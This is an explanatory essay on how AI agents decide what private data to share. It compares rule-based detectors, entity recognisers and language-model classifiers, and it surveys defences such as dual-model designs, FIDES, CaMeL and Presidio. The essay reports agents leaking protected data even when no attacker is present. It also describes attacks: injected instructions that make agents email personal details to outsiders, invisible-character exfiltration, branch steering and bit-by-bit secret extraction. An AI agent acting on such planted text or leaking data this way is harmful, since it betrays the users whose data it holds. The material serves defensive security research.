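# Language Models or Deterministic Classifiers for Deciding What Private Data an AI Agent May Share

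## What an agent decides when it shares private data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools, such as email or search, to carry out a user's task. Many agents need access to private data, such as a calendar or mailbox, to be useful. When such an agent writes to someone outside, it may include some of that data. The release decision is whether a given piece of private data may go to a given recipient for a given task. Engineers can leave this decision to written rules and small programs that recognise details such as names and numbers, to a language model, or to a combination of the two. Security researchers disagree about which arrangement is safer, partly because some of the people whose text reaches the agent want to influence the decision.

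### A clinic appointment

An assistant might have access to a user's mailbox and to a profile that lists her name, date of birth, phone number, insurance number, allergies, employer and past psychiatric treatment. She tells it to book a clinic appointment about a rash. When the assistant writes to the clinic, the clinic offers Thursday at ten and asks for her name, date of birth, phone number and allergies. It also asks for her employer and her full psychiatric history, which aren't needed to book the appointment. The assistant must decide which of these details to include in its reply.

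*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) includes a very similar case in a test of personal assistants. Each invented user has a profile of 26 fields, and the tasks include making a doctor's appointment and booking a restaurant. A third party asks for one field at a time, and the agent either shares it or refuses. An agent that refuses every request can't complete the booking.

The assistant can read text from three parties. The user writes the task and any standing instructions about what she is willing to share. The clinic writes messages that the assistant has to read to finish the job. The third party is any outsider who has her address and has already emailed her, such as a shop, a former landlord or a stranger. Outsiders have no part in the booking and may not know about it. But other people wrote most of what is in the user's mailbox, and the assistant will read outsiders'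 emails if it searches there for, say, the insurance number.

The data may describe someone who is neither the user nor the recipient. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this data subject from the agent that holds the data and the recipient who asks for it. In the paper's running scenario, Jane Thompson's agent holds Mark Evans's mental health diagnosis, and Evans's ex-wife wants it. The same problem could arise in the clinic example if the user's sister has written to her about having an illness and the clinic asks about family history.

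### How text can steer the decision

The clinic's list may be too long only because nobody has trimmed an old form. Bagdasarian and colleagues call a party that simply asks for too much "context-preserving". They call a party "context-hijacking" if it invents circumstances under which sharing would be reasonable, as a phishing email does.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that a language model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will pick it up. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's model approve the candidate. For the booking assistant, the text could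 be in an old email in the mailbox or in the clinic's reply.

The weakness arises because the developer's instructions, the user's task and a stranger's email all reach the language model as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments it processes), and the model predicts the next token from everything so far. David C compares this with databases, which would once run a command that a visitor typed into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending the typed text separately from the command, so that the database never executes it. Language models have no such separation, and he thinks there may never be a full equivalent. He advises limiting what a misled model can do, and researchers had already described six design patterns for agents that do this.

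Injection is also only part of the problem. Shim and colleagues leave it out of their threat model and allow the adversary only ordinary requests. They argue that when a language model judges privacy from a conversation the adversary helps to write, "the enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". A model that ignored every injected command would still have to judge whether the reason the clinic gives for wanting a psychiatric history is a good one.

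### When a flow of information is appropriate

Judging that reason requires a standard for what is proper to share, and most research on agents uses the theory of contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that gathering and passing on information should follow the norms of the context in which it happens. The theory defines privacy as information flow that follows those norms. For example, a patient who describes a rash to a doctor loses no privacy, because patients are expected to tell doctors their symptoms.

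Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, divides a flow of information into five parts: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the "transmission principle", meaning the terms on which the information is shared. These terms include consent, notice, confidence, legal duty and sale. Someone other than the subject may give consent. Nissenbaum cites a US health privacy rule that lets a provider show patients their own psychotherapy notes only if the psychiatrist approves.

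Suppose that a shop's email in the user's mailbox asks customers about their allergies, so that it can recommend products. The assistant could send the same record to either party:

| Part of the flow | Reply to the clinic | Reply to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
| Sender | The assistant, for the user | The assistant, for the user |
| Recipient | A clinic about to treat her | A shop that sells to her |
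| Type of information | Allergy record | Allergy record |
| Terms of transfer | In confidence, for her care | For marketing, with no promise of confidence |

The record is the same in both columns. Only the recipient and the terms differ, and they make the first flow proper and the second improper. Bit by Bit's *Privacy* gives a similar example from medicine, in which many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. A rule that allowed sharing with clinics but not with businesses would wrongly block some proper sharing. A restaurant is a business, and Bagdasarian and colleagues say an assistant may properly tell a restaurant about a diner's allergies.

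Nissenbaum insists that a description of a flow is ambiguous unless it specifies all five parts. She cites two large surveys in which she and Kirsten Martin varied the parts of short invented scenarios. When a description left out a part, people interpreted it in different ways. She also reports that Anupam Datta, who helped formalise the theory, proposed adding a sixth part for how the recipient uses the information, and she is increasingly persuaded by the idea. An agent would find this part hard to assess because it usually has only the recipient's word for how the data will be used.

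Researchers who test agents tend to require that a disclosure be necessary for the task, which Nissenbaum does not. She rejects definitions that equate privacy with secrecy or with data minimisation, the practice of giving a recipient only the data its task needs. On her account, a psychiatric history sent to a clinic in confidence might be a normal flow within health care. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of agents that pass data to third-party tools, requires a disclosure to be both appropriate for the recipient and necessary for the user's task. Under that test, the agent should withhold the psychiatric history. The stricter test suits a booking and is easier to score, but it will sometimes be wrong, because a doctor may have a good reason to ask something the user did not foresee when instructing the agent. Bagdasarian and colleagues acknowledge such cases and have their agent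 refer them to the user.

### Two questions and three kinds of classifier

Before releasing data, the agent must therefore decide what the data is and whether it may go to this recipient now. The profile entry "penicillin, severe reaction" is a user's allergy regardless of who asks for it, but whether the agent may share it depends on the rest of the table above.

Three kinds of classifier can help decide what an agent shares. A rule-based detector is a program that finds data using written patterns, lists or checksums, with no learned part. It will find the insurance number if the number has a fixed format. An entity recogniser (NER, for named-entity recognition) is a tool, usually a small trained model, that labels spans of text using a fixed set of categories such as person or location. It can find the user's name in a sentence even when no written pattern would match it. A language-model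 classifier is a generative language model that takes instructions in words and returns a label. An engineer can give it the draft reply, the task and the recipient, and ask whether the reply may be sent.

Detectors and recognisers identify what the data is, but not whether a particular recipient should get it. A system that blocks everything they find would never let a clinic receive a patient's name. Engineers can do better with a table that lists which types of data each kind of recipient may receive. Bagdasarian and colleagues object that such a table covers only the fields and contexts someone thought of beforehand, and that it cannot keep up once the data includes emails, texts and images. *Say Something Else* (2026) likewise argues that fixed filtering rules are not enough on their own, because a detail someone would tell a close friend may be risky to tell a manager.

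Nissenbaum leaves somewhat more room for rules. She notes that a hospital setting limits which people and types of information can appear in an access system, so a designer may fix some of the five parts in advance. The same might be true of an assistant that only books medical appointments from a short profile, but probably not of one that can search a whole mailbox, which is why engineers ask language models both questions.

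### What "deterministic" can mean

People who distrust language models in this role often ask for something deterministic instead. Strictly, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. In arguments about agents, the word also tends to imply that the program cannot follow instructions and that it works by rules a person can read. David C recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which suggests that he mainly wants safeguards that cannot follow instructions.

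| Kind of classifier | Same output for the same input | Unable to follow instructions in the text | Works by rules a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based detector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural entity recogniser | Yes | Yes | No |
| Language-model classifier | Only under controlled settings | No | No |

A neural entity recogniser can be deterministic without being explainable or correct. Its learned weights stay fixed after training, so the same email always gets the same labels. If the email contains a command, the recogniser labels those words like any others, since it can only attach labels. But nobody can point to the rule by which it labels "Jordan" a person in one email and a country in the next. It can also mislabel a word, and it will repeat that mistake each time it processes the same email.

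Repeatable output does not by itself protect against an attacker. If a language model were set to always return the same label for the same text, an injected email that changed "block" to "allow" would do so every time. Repeatability does help with testing and auditing, but agents in ordinary use lack it. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on the same 936 office tasks five times. The share of tasks in which an agent leaked protected data at least once was 4 to 19 percentage points higher over five runs than in the first run alone. These figures are for whole agents that work through many steps, so a classifier that returns one label may well vary less.

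An injected instruction can do less direct harm through a language-model classifier than through the agent, because the classifier only returns a label and does not send email. At worst, the instruction makes the label wrong, which causes harm when the agent acts on that label.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the assistant's draft reply to the clinic contains ten personal details. The booking requires only the name, date of birth, phone number and allergies. The other six, including the employer and psychiatric history, should not be shared. A classifier removes five of those six, but it also removes the phone number.

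Recall is the share of sensitive items a classifier finds, and the miss rate is the share it fails to find. Here it found five out of six, so recall is 83% and the miss rate is 17%. The phone number is a false positive, an item blocked or removed although sharing it was appropriate. Without it, the clinic cannot call if the doctor is ill on Thursday. These figures don't show which item the classifier missed, so they would be the same whether it was the psychiatric history or something less sensitive.

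The two questions inside the release decision also give two different scores. An entity recogniser that marks all ten details has a recall of 100% on the question of what the data is. If the assistant then deletes everything marked, nothing improper goes out, four of the ten deletions are false positives and the user has no appointment. Comparing that 100% with the 83% of a classifier that weighed the recipient would be a mistake. (Some authors also turn the terms round. For Bagdasarian and colleagues, a false positive is a piece of irrelevant private data that their filter lets the agent have.)

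Scoring an agent's decisions about what to share with whom requires an answer key, and people disagree about what belongs in it. Guo and colleagues had a language model judge each candidate item from the standpoints of someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. They counted an item as protected only if all three agreed that sharing it was wrong, and they checked the result against the text of a privacy law. The resulting key is clear, but it leaves out the doubtful cases, which would give a real assistant the most trouble.

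### An experiment on data seen during a task

Prompt injection is a greater threat to private data if it can expose more than the material the attacker controls. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) tested whether it can in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*. They used AgentDojo, a standard test environment in which agents carry out simulated office and household tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. AgentDojo's existing data-theft scenarios targeted information inside the attacker-controlled material, such as a security code in an email. Alizadeh and colleagues targeted any data the agent had seen earlier in the task.

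Their agent worked for a customer of a fictitious bank and had 11 tools and 16 tasks. The planted text was an instruction to email personal details to an outside address. In its four versions, the details were ordinary ones (such as the account balance and home address), the password alone, or the password with one or two other details. The researchers ran every version against every task and counted an attack as successful if any of the requested data got out.

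On average, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models and about 40% of the time against Llama 4, but the rate varied widely between versions of the attack. The request that left out the password succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the request for the password alone failed every time against every model except Llama 4. When the attacker asked for the password and one other detail, the models often sent the other detail and withheld the password. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 sent the password, in 3 and 2 of the 16 tasks respectively. When the attacker added a second ordinary detail to the request, some of the models that had previously withheld the password leaked it.

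The team then wrote 32 more tasks covering more than 30 types of personal data, bringing the total to 48, and ran them on GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded about 15% of the time. They succeeded more often when the user's own request involved looking up account details or authorising something, and less often when it was to move money. A planted request to fetch and send data presumably stands out less when the agent's task already involves fetching data. That would make the booking assistant more vulnerable, because its job is to look things up in a profile and send them to a stranger.

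The results for the defences also changed on the larger set of tasks. On the original 16 tasks, two of the defences that came with AgentDojo cut successful attacks on GPT-4o to zero. One was a small trained classifier that scans incoming text for injections and halts the agent when it finds one. The other repeats the user's request after each tool call. On the 48 tasks, no defence stopped every attack. Repeating the request lost most of its protective effect. The classifier still stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed substantially fewer of its ordinary tasks.

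All six models date from 2023 to early 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 4. The best models have improved a great deal since. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers had 15 attempts. They succeeded 2.0% of the time with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. None of 129 browser scenarios produced a successful attack.

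The improvement is uneven across models and settings. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, some old and some fairly new, as command-line agents. Attack success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, with a mean of 19.6%. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved an 85% success rate against a commercial computer-use agent by planting instructions in software installation guides, which such agents are meant to follow. The *INFUSE* mean is close to the 20% that Alizadeh and colleagues found, but the tasks and the attackers' aims differ too much for the comparison to show whether there is a trend.

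Resistance to injection also does not guarantee that an agent will decide well what to share. The tests by Guo and colleagues involved no attacker. They used ordinary-sounding instructions, such as to make a briefing self-contained, that gave agents an opening to include more than they should. Claude Opus 5, which Gray Swan's attackers had little success against, leaked protected data in 32.5% of tasks on the first run, the lowest rate among the 12 agents. The highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates overstate everyday leakage because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked.

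The agents leaked kinds of data similar to those leaked in the banking experiment. On average, they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of the cases where they should have protected them, US social security numbers in 29.4%, booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. A card number is recognisable as private in any context, and a pattern with a checksum can find it. A classifier generally needs information about the recipient to determine that a preference or a booking should stay private.

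## How the agent's design limits what a classifier can give away

Engineers can limit the damage an agent can do before they choose a classifier, by restricting what it can send and to whom. If an agent can email anyone and attach anything, one wrong "allow" can send a psychiatric history to a stranger. The same mistake does much less harm when the agent can only fill in four fields on a form addressed to one clinic.

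*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no access to tools that could expose or corrupt data. Its output needs limits too, because a link in a reply can carry private data to whoever runs the linked site. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can meet this standard, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

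### Six patterns applied to the clinic booking

In the action-selector pattern, the language model only picks from a menu of actions that a programmer wrote in advance, and it never sees the results. When the user asks for an appointment about a rash, the model picks "send the standard booking form", which contains the four details a booking requires. The programmer has already decided what data each action on the menu shares. The model still has to classify the user's request, and a mistake would send the wrong form, perhaps one that includes her insurance number. Because the model never reads the clinic's text, that text can't influence its choice, but the assistant also can't accept the clinic's offer of an appointment on Thursday at ten.

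A plan-then-execute agent reads replies, but only after it commits to a list of actions that no reply can change. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count AirGapAgent among the earlier designs that protect an agent's actions in this way. In their example, a user wants today's schedule sent to his boss, so the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the boss's address. An attacker who plants text in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but can change the body of the email freely. For the booking, the agent would plan to read the clinic's message, look up the details and reply to the clinic. A model that has read the message would still decide which details belong in the reply. If it mislabeled the psychiatric history, the agent would send that history to the clinic, but to nobody else.

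Fixing the recipient doesn't protect private data when the recipient is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an email and calendar assistant whose user asks it to answer an attacker's message. Hidden text in that message could make the assistant search for more private information and encode it in the reply in invisible characters, while still following the steps the user asked for. The user could review the draft before it is sent, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think even a vigilant user might miss the hidden information.

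The map-reduce pattern suits a search through the mailbox, such as one for the insurance number. Each model call reads one email and returns a constrained answer, such as yes or no to whether it contains policy details. A later step collects the emails marked yes. A planted email can cause the model to mislabel it, but it can't change the labels on other emails. Ordinary mistakes may matter more here. If one call wrongly marks the sister's email about her illness as relevant, the later step may pass it to the clinic even without an attacker.

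*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed the dual-model design that several later systems build on. A privileged model takes the user's instructions and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the quarantined model's output in a variable. The privileged model can have the controller put that variable into an email without seeing its contents. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

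For the booking, the quarantined model could read the clinic's message and return a selection from the profile's fields. Making that selection is still a classification step, and the clinic's wording can influence it. If the model wrongly selects the psychiatric history, the agent sends it unless a later rule removes it. The risk grows if the quarantined model also drafts the reply, because it then needs the private data itself and can put any of it into the draft. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection.

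In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program before it sees any untrusted text. The program can contain conditions, such as including the allergies if the clinic asks for them. A quarantined model judges whether the condition holds, and if it judges wrongly, the program takes the wrong branch. The damage depends on what that branch does, and the clinic's text cannot add a branch that sends psychiatric records if the program has none.

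Context minimisation removes text from the model's input once it is no longer needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use it mainly against hostile text in the user's own request, which the user may have pasted from elsewhere. In one of their cases, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, consults a database or a doctor and then explains the diagnosis. Even if the system deletes the patient's words before the last step, the summary can pass an injection on to that step, so they suggest a summary with fixed fields and no free text. The booking assistant could likewise reduce the clinic's message to a list of requested fields and delete the message before drafting its reply. A wrong entry in the list would still put a field into the reply, but the clinic's arguments for including that field would no longer be in the drafting model's input.

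Some engineers leave the agent's powers as they are and put a classifier in front of it. In one of the paper's cases, a classifier decides whether each request to a furniture shop's chatbot is about furniture. A customer can get past it by asking about a sofa and something forbidden in the same message, because the classifier returns one label for the whole request. The paper's booking assistant faces a similar request, for a table for six and a list of the allergies that earlier customers reported. A topic classifier could correctly label this as a booking request and still let the agent leak the list. A release classifier has the same weakness if it returns a single "allow" for a whole draft. Labelling each detail separately avoids this problem.

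### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels data and uses a program to block any flow the labels forbid. Two systems applied it to AI agents in 2025. Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed CaMeL, and Microsoft developed FIDES, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents.

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people who may read both items may read the result. A program checks the labels before each tool call. One policy permits a consequential action only if trusted data led to it. Another permits a message only if every recipient may read its contents.

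Suppose the allergy record has the permitted readers {user, clinic} and the sister's email has {user, sister}. A reply that contains only the allergy record can go to the clinic. Only the user may read a reply that draws on both, so under the second policy the program blocks that reply to the clinic, whatever reason the clinic gave for asking.

CaMeL combines similar labels with the code-then-execute pattern. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, each value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Short Python functions check these records at each tool call and return allow or deny. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program before any data arrives. FIDES lets the planning model read untrusted data partway through a task, but the agent can then no longer use tools that require a trusted context.

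### Who assigns the labels

Neither system can determine on its own that a clinic may read an allergy record. Costa and colleagues assume that data arrives with labels or that a program can infer them. For an email, they treat the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. This rule is cautious because those people have already seen the email, but it would also stop the assistant from giving the clinic an insurance number found in a message from the insurer. A profile has no sender or recipients, so somebody has to make most of the release decision in advance by choosing which outsiders may read each field.

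If an entity recogniser or a language model assigns the labels, the enforcement program acts on any mistakes it makes. Say a classifier mistakes a psychiatrist's letter for routine correspondence and gives it the readers {user, clinic}. The program will then correctly follow the label and let the letter go to the clinic every time. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give machine-checked proofs that, in agents written in their programming language, secrets can't affect what an outsider sees, apart from whether the program finishes. They say this depends on the developer labelling the sources correctly and keeping the checks at the points where data leaves.

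The tests of FIDES did not measure labelling errors. AgentDojo comes without labels, so Costa and colleagues added their own, marking a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. Their integrity labels were therefore right for every attack in the test. An engineer can't label a real mailbox this way, because they don't know which fields future attacks will use.

Strict labels block useful work, so designers add ways to relax them. In FIDES, the planning model can send a quarantined model a question about hidden data and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options. The answer stays untrusted, but its label also records its type. A policy may let a yes-or-no value influence a consequential action, on the grounds that an attacker controls at most one bit. The published evaluation did not include restricted answers because few of the benchmark's tasks needed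 them. Garby and colleagues provide an explicit instruction that relabels untrusted data as trusted. Their example program sorts emails and accepts only answers from a small set of tags.

Both of these mechanisms concern trust. Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted, while declassification means lowering the secrecy of private data. A release decision is usually a declassification. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) extended FIDES so that an agent can ask the user to endorse an email once, when it would otherwise need approval for ten separate actions based on it. They chose not to offer declassification in the same way, because they argue that whether to release private information depends so heavily on the situation that the user should approve each call. Willison doubts that such approvals work, because users learn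 to click "OK" as fast as they can.

### What enforcement achieves and what it costs

When the labels are right, enforcement stops nearly all the attacks in the benchmarks, but the agent completes fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent running GPT-4o and none on FIDES with its policies enforced. Without any attack, FIDES completed 59.0% of the office tasks and 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 75.0% and 98.8% for the ordinary agent, which had no policies to follow.

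In 2026, Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 67% of runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Their own agent, Randori, completed 75% with enforcement always on, partly because its planning model can write endorsements into the program before it reads outside data. The margins of error are wide because there are so few tasks.

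Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't separate a genuine instruction from a false one when the user has told the agent to follow the file. The booking assistant has a similar problem if the user tells it to share whatever the clinic asks for.

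Some of the drawbacks arise because the planning model doesn't take the policies into account. Prudentia, an agent built by Kolluri and colleagues, gives its planning model the labels and policies so that it can look for a permitted route. With OpenAI's o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks and needed about 19 user approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. Speed is another drawback, as *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

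*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that connected CaMeL agents can leak private data even when each agent meets its own guarantee. The researchers connected three agents: one that reads a database, one that sends messages and one that directs the other two. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague. The directing agent pasted text from the database into its instruction to the messaging agent, which treated all of it as the user's command and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. A booking assistant that hands its replies to a separate email agent could fail in the same way.

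Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the 12.9%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence, might still succeed. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures arose because the program was complete before the agent had seen any data. These tests used no policies on who may read what, so they measure how well the defences protect the agent's actions, not its decisions about releasing data.

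A weakness called branch steering bears more directly on classifiers. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes how an attacker who can't add an action to the plan can give the quarantined model false information, so that the agent follows a harmful branch already in the plan. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that operate websites. The attacks succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain dual-model agent, almost as often as against an agent with no separation (94.4%). Limiting an attacker's influence to one bit therefore doesn't keep the harm small if that bit decides whether the agent sends or withholds a record.

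Zingrillo and colleagues' system, COBRA, decides in advance which destinations and values each branch may use, and it asks the user for any critical value that no trusted source can supply. None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against it, and its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 97% of the plain dual-model agent's. But they designed each group of attacks to test one of COBRA's components, so the high success rate against the older design is more informative than the zero success rate against COBRA.

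Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the agent's program before it runs. Their checker translates the program into a finite set of states and tests every possible path against a rule, such as "no message goes to an untrusted recipient". If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path so the planning model can rewrite the program. An engineer could use this to reject any booking program that could send a health record before the user approves, though the check would rely on the same labels as the rest of the system.

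### How much a label can reveal

Restricting a classifier to a few labels limits what it can pass on, but the label itself can leak private data. Suppose a quarantined model reads both the clinic's message and the user's records, and the clinic can tell which label the model returned from whether the assistant replies. Text in the message could make the label depend on something in the records. A call that returns one of m labels reveals at most log₂(m) bits, so a yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit and a choice among eight categories at most three. Selecting any subset of the 26 fields in an AirGapAgent profile can reveal up to 26 bits, because each field is a separate yes-or-no choice.

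After n calls with m possible outputs each, an outsider may have learned as much as n × log₂(m) bits. A 16-digit card number has 10¹⁵ possible values, or about 50 bits, because its last digit is a check digit computed from the other 15. Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so about 50 answers can be enough to recover the number. Two calls could also be enough if each can select any subset of 26 fields, since each selection can reveal up to 26 bits.

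Garby and colleagues identified a leak in CaMeL. When a policy blocks a run, a loop outside the system's label tracking starts another. Whether the policy blocks a run can depend on a secret, so repeated runs can reveal the whole secret one bit at a time. Costa and colleagues deliberately left a related gap in FIDES because they judged that closing it would block too much ordinary work. The FIDES guarantee covers private data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer could infer from which tools the agent calls.

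Engineers therefore need to count a classifier's calls and cap them. How much a cap protects depends on the secret. The table shows how many possible values would remain after ten yes-or-no answers if every value were equally likely and each answer ruled out half of those left.

| Secret | Possible values | Answers needed to find it | Values left after ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number with check digit | 10¹⁵ | 50 | About a trillion |
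| Date of birth within a century | About 36,500 | 16 | About 36 |
| Four-digit PIN | 10,000 | 14 | About 10 |
| Whether she has had psychiatric treatment | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The count has to cover every conversation in which the classifier reads the same secret, or an attacker who reaches the cap can start a new conversation the next day. Refusals and errors also count as outcomes if the attacker can notice them. A yes-or-no classifier that sometimes fails has three visible outcomes, which raises the limit from 1 bit to about 1.6. CaMeLoT's advance check can't enforce the cap because it ignores how many times a loop runs, so the agent needs to keep count while it works.

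The bound covers only what the label reveals, and a single "allow" can still release a document of any length. That risk depends on which recipients and fields the design permits. A cap also can't protect the fact of psychiatric treatment, because one answer gives it away. Engineers can protect that fact only by keeping it from any model that reads the clinic's text, or by keeping the clinic from seeing any effect of the answer.

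## The case for rules and entity recognisers

Even when an agent's design limits what it can send, something still has to decide what to allow and what to block. Many security engineers think that a model that follows instructions should never make that decision. In their 2026 guidance for companies that run agents, Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and three AWS colleagues write that "the model is never the control." Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises the controls they recommend. Before the model receives anything, a program fetches only the records that the user may see. When the agent calls a tool, a policy engine refuses the call unless a rule permits it. Filters then redact personal data from the output, and a person approves high-impact actions regardless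 of the system's confidence.

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that a language model has no reliable way to enforce a boundary that a developer tells it to respect, and that an injected instruction can override the developer's. AWS therefore wants fixed, fully specified controls outside the agent's reasoning. It also sells such controls. It doesn't exclude models altogether, since one of its products uses small AI classifiers to look for injections. It expects that specialised agents might one day replace some of the fixed rules, but for now it wants the final decision to rest on rules.

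For the booking assistant, a recogniser would find the private data in a draft, and a table would determine what happens to each item.

### How a recogniser finds private data

Many engineers use Microsoft's free toolkit, Presidio, for the first step. *Presidio Analyzer* describes it as a set of recognisers, each detecting one or more types of data. Each match has a type, a position in the text and a score from 0 to 1.

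The simplest recognisers match patterns. A US zip code is five digits, sometimes followed by a hyphen and four more, but many numbers unrelated to addresses have the same form. In one of Microsoft's examples for its Presidio tool, a match on this pattern alone gets a confidence score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" appears nearby, Presidio adds 0.35 and then raises any total below 0.4 to 0.4, so the number in "My zip code is 90210" scores 0.4.

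Some numbers contain a check digit, which lets a program rule out most false matches. Nearly all credit cards use the Luhn checksum, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*. To check a 16-digit number, the program doubles every other digit, starting with the first. It subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. Ground Labs, a company that sells data-discovery software, uses the sample number 4417 1234 5678 9113:

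| Step | 4417 | 1234 | 5678 | 9113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every other digit | 8, 4, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 6, 4 | 10, 6, 14, 8 | 18, 1, 2, 3 |
| Subtract 9 from results above 9 | 8, 4, 2, 7 | 2, 2, 6, 4 | 1, 6, 5, 8 | 9, 1, 2, 3 |
| Add up | 21 | 14 | 20 | 15 |

The total is 70, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail. Presidio raises the score to 1.0 when a checksum passes, which is slightly too high, because one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes by chance. A long spreadsheet of order numbers could produce many false positives. US social security numbers have no check digit, and Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* shows that the toolkit detects them using the pattern and nearby words.

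Lists handle terms that an engineer knows in advance. Presidio marks every term on a deny list, so with a list of titles it marks "Professor" in "Professor Plum" with a score of 1.0. An allow list stops Presidio from marking the terms on it. The booking assistant could have a deny list of the user's relatives and an allow list containing the clinic's name.

Presidio finds people's names with a neural tagger, which splits a sentence into tokens and scores each token for every label in its set, such as person, location and organisation. The label "O" means the token belongs to no entity. For "Jordan" in "Jordan called about the rash", the scores might be 0.90 for person, 0.06 for location and 0.04 for "O". The tagger picks the label with the highest score and joins neighbouring tokens into one span, so that a first name and surname count as one person. Presidio then translates the tagger's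 labels into its own. In Microsoft's *Transformers based Named Entity Recognition models*, for example, "patient" and "staff" both become "person".

Finally, the engineer sets a threshold, and the program ignores any match that scores below it. The default is 0.35 in software from deepset that connects Presidio to language-model applications. The company suggests raising the threshold to about 0.7 when false positives are the main worry and lowering it when missed matches are the main worry. The zip code above would count as a match at 0.35 but not at 0.7.

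The threshold is less useful for names. Presidio's default tagger comes from the software library spaCy, and Microsoft's *Configuring the NER model* explains that spaCy's models generally give no confidence for individual predictions. Presidio instead gives every name the same score, normally 0.85. A threshold of 0.7 therefore discards the genuine zip code and keeps every word the tagger has mistaken for a name.

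### Running the booking through a table

Once the program knows the type of each item, it can look up what to do. A small table for the booking assistant might look like this:

| Type of data | Clinic | Shop | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Allow | Allow | Mask |
| Date of birth | Allow | Mask | Mask |
| Phone number | Allow | Mask | Mask |
| Allergies | Allow | Block | Block |
| Employer | Mask | Mask | Mask |
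| Psychiatric history | Block | Block | Block |
| Card number | Block | Allow | Block |

"Mask" replaces the item with a placeholder, such as "[employer]". "Block" stops the message until the agent removes the item. Psychiatric history needs "Block" because a placeholder would reveal to the clinic that there is a history to withhold.

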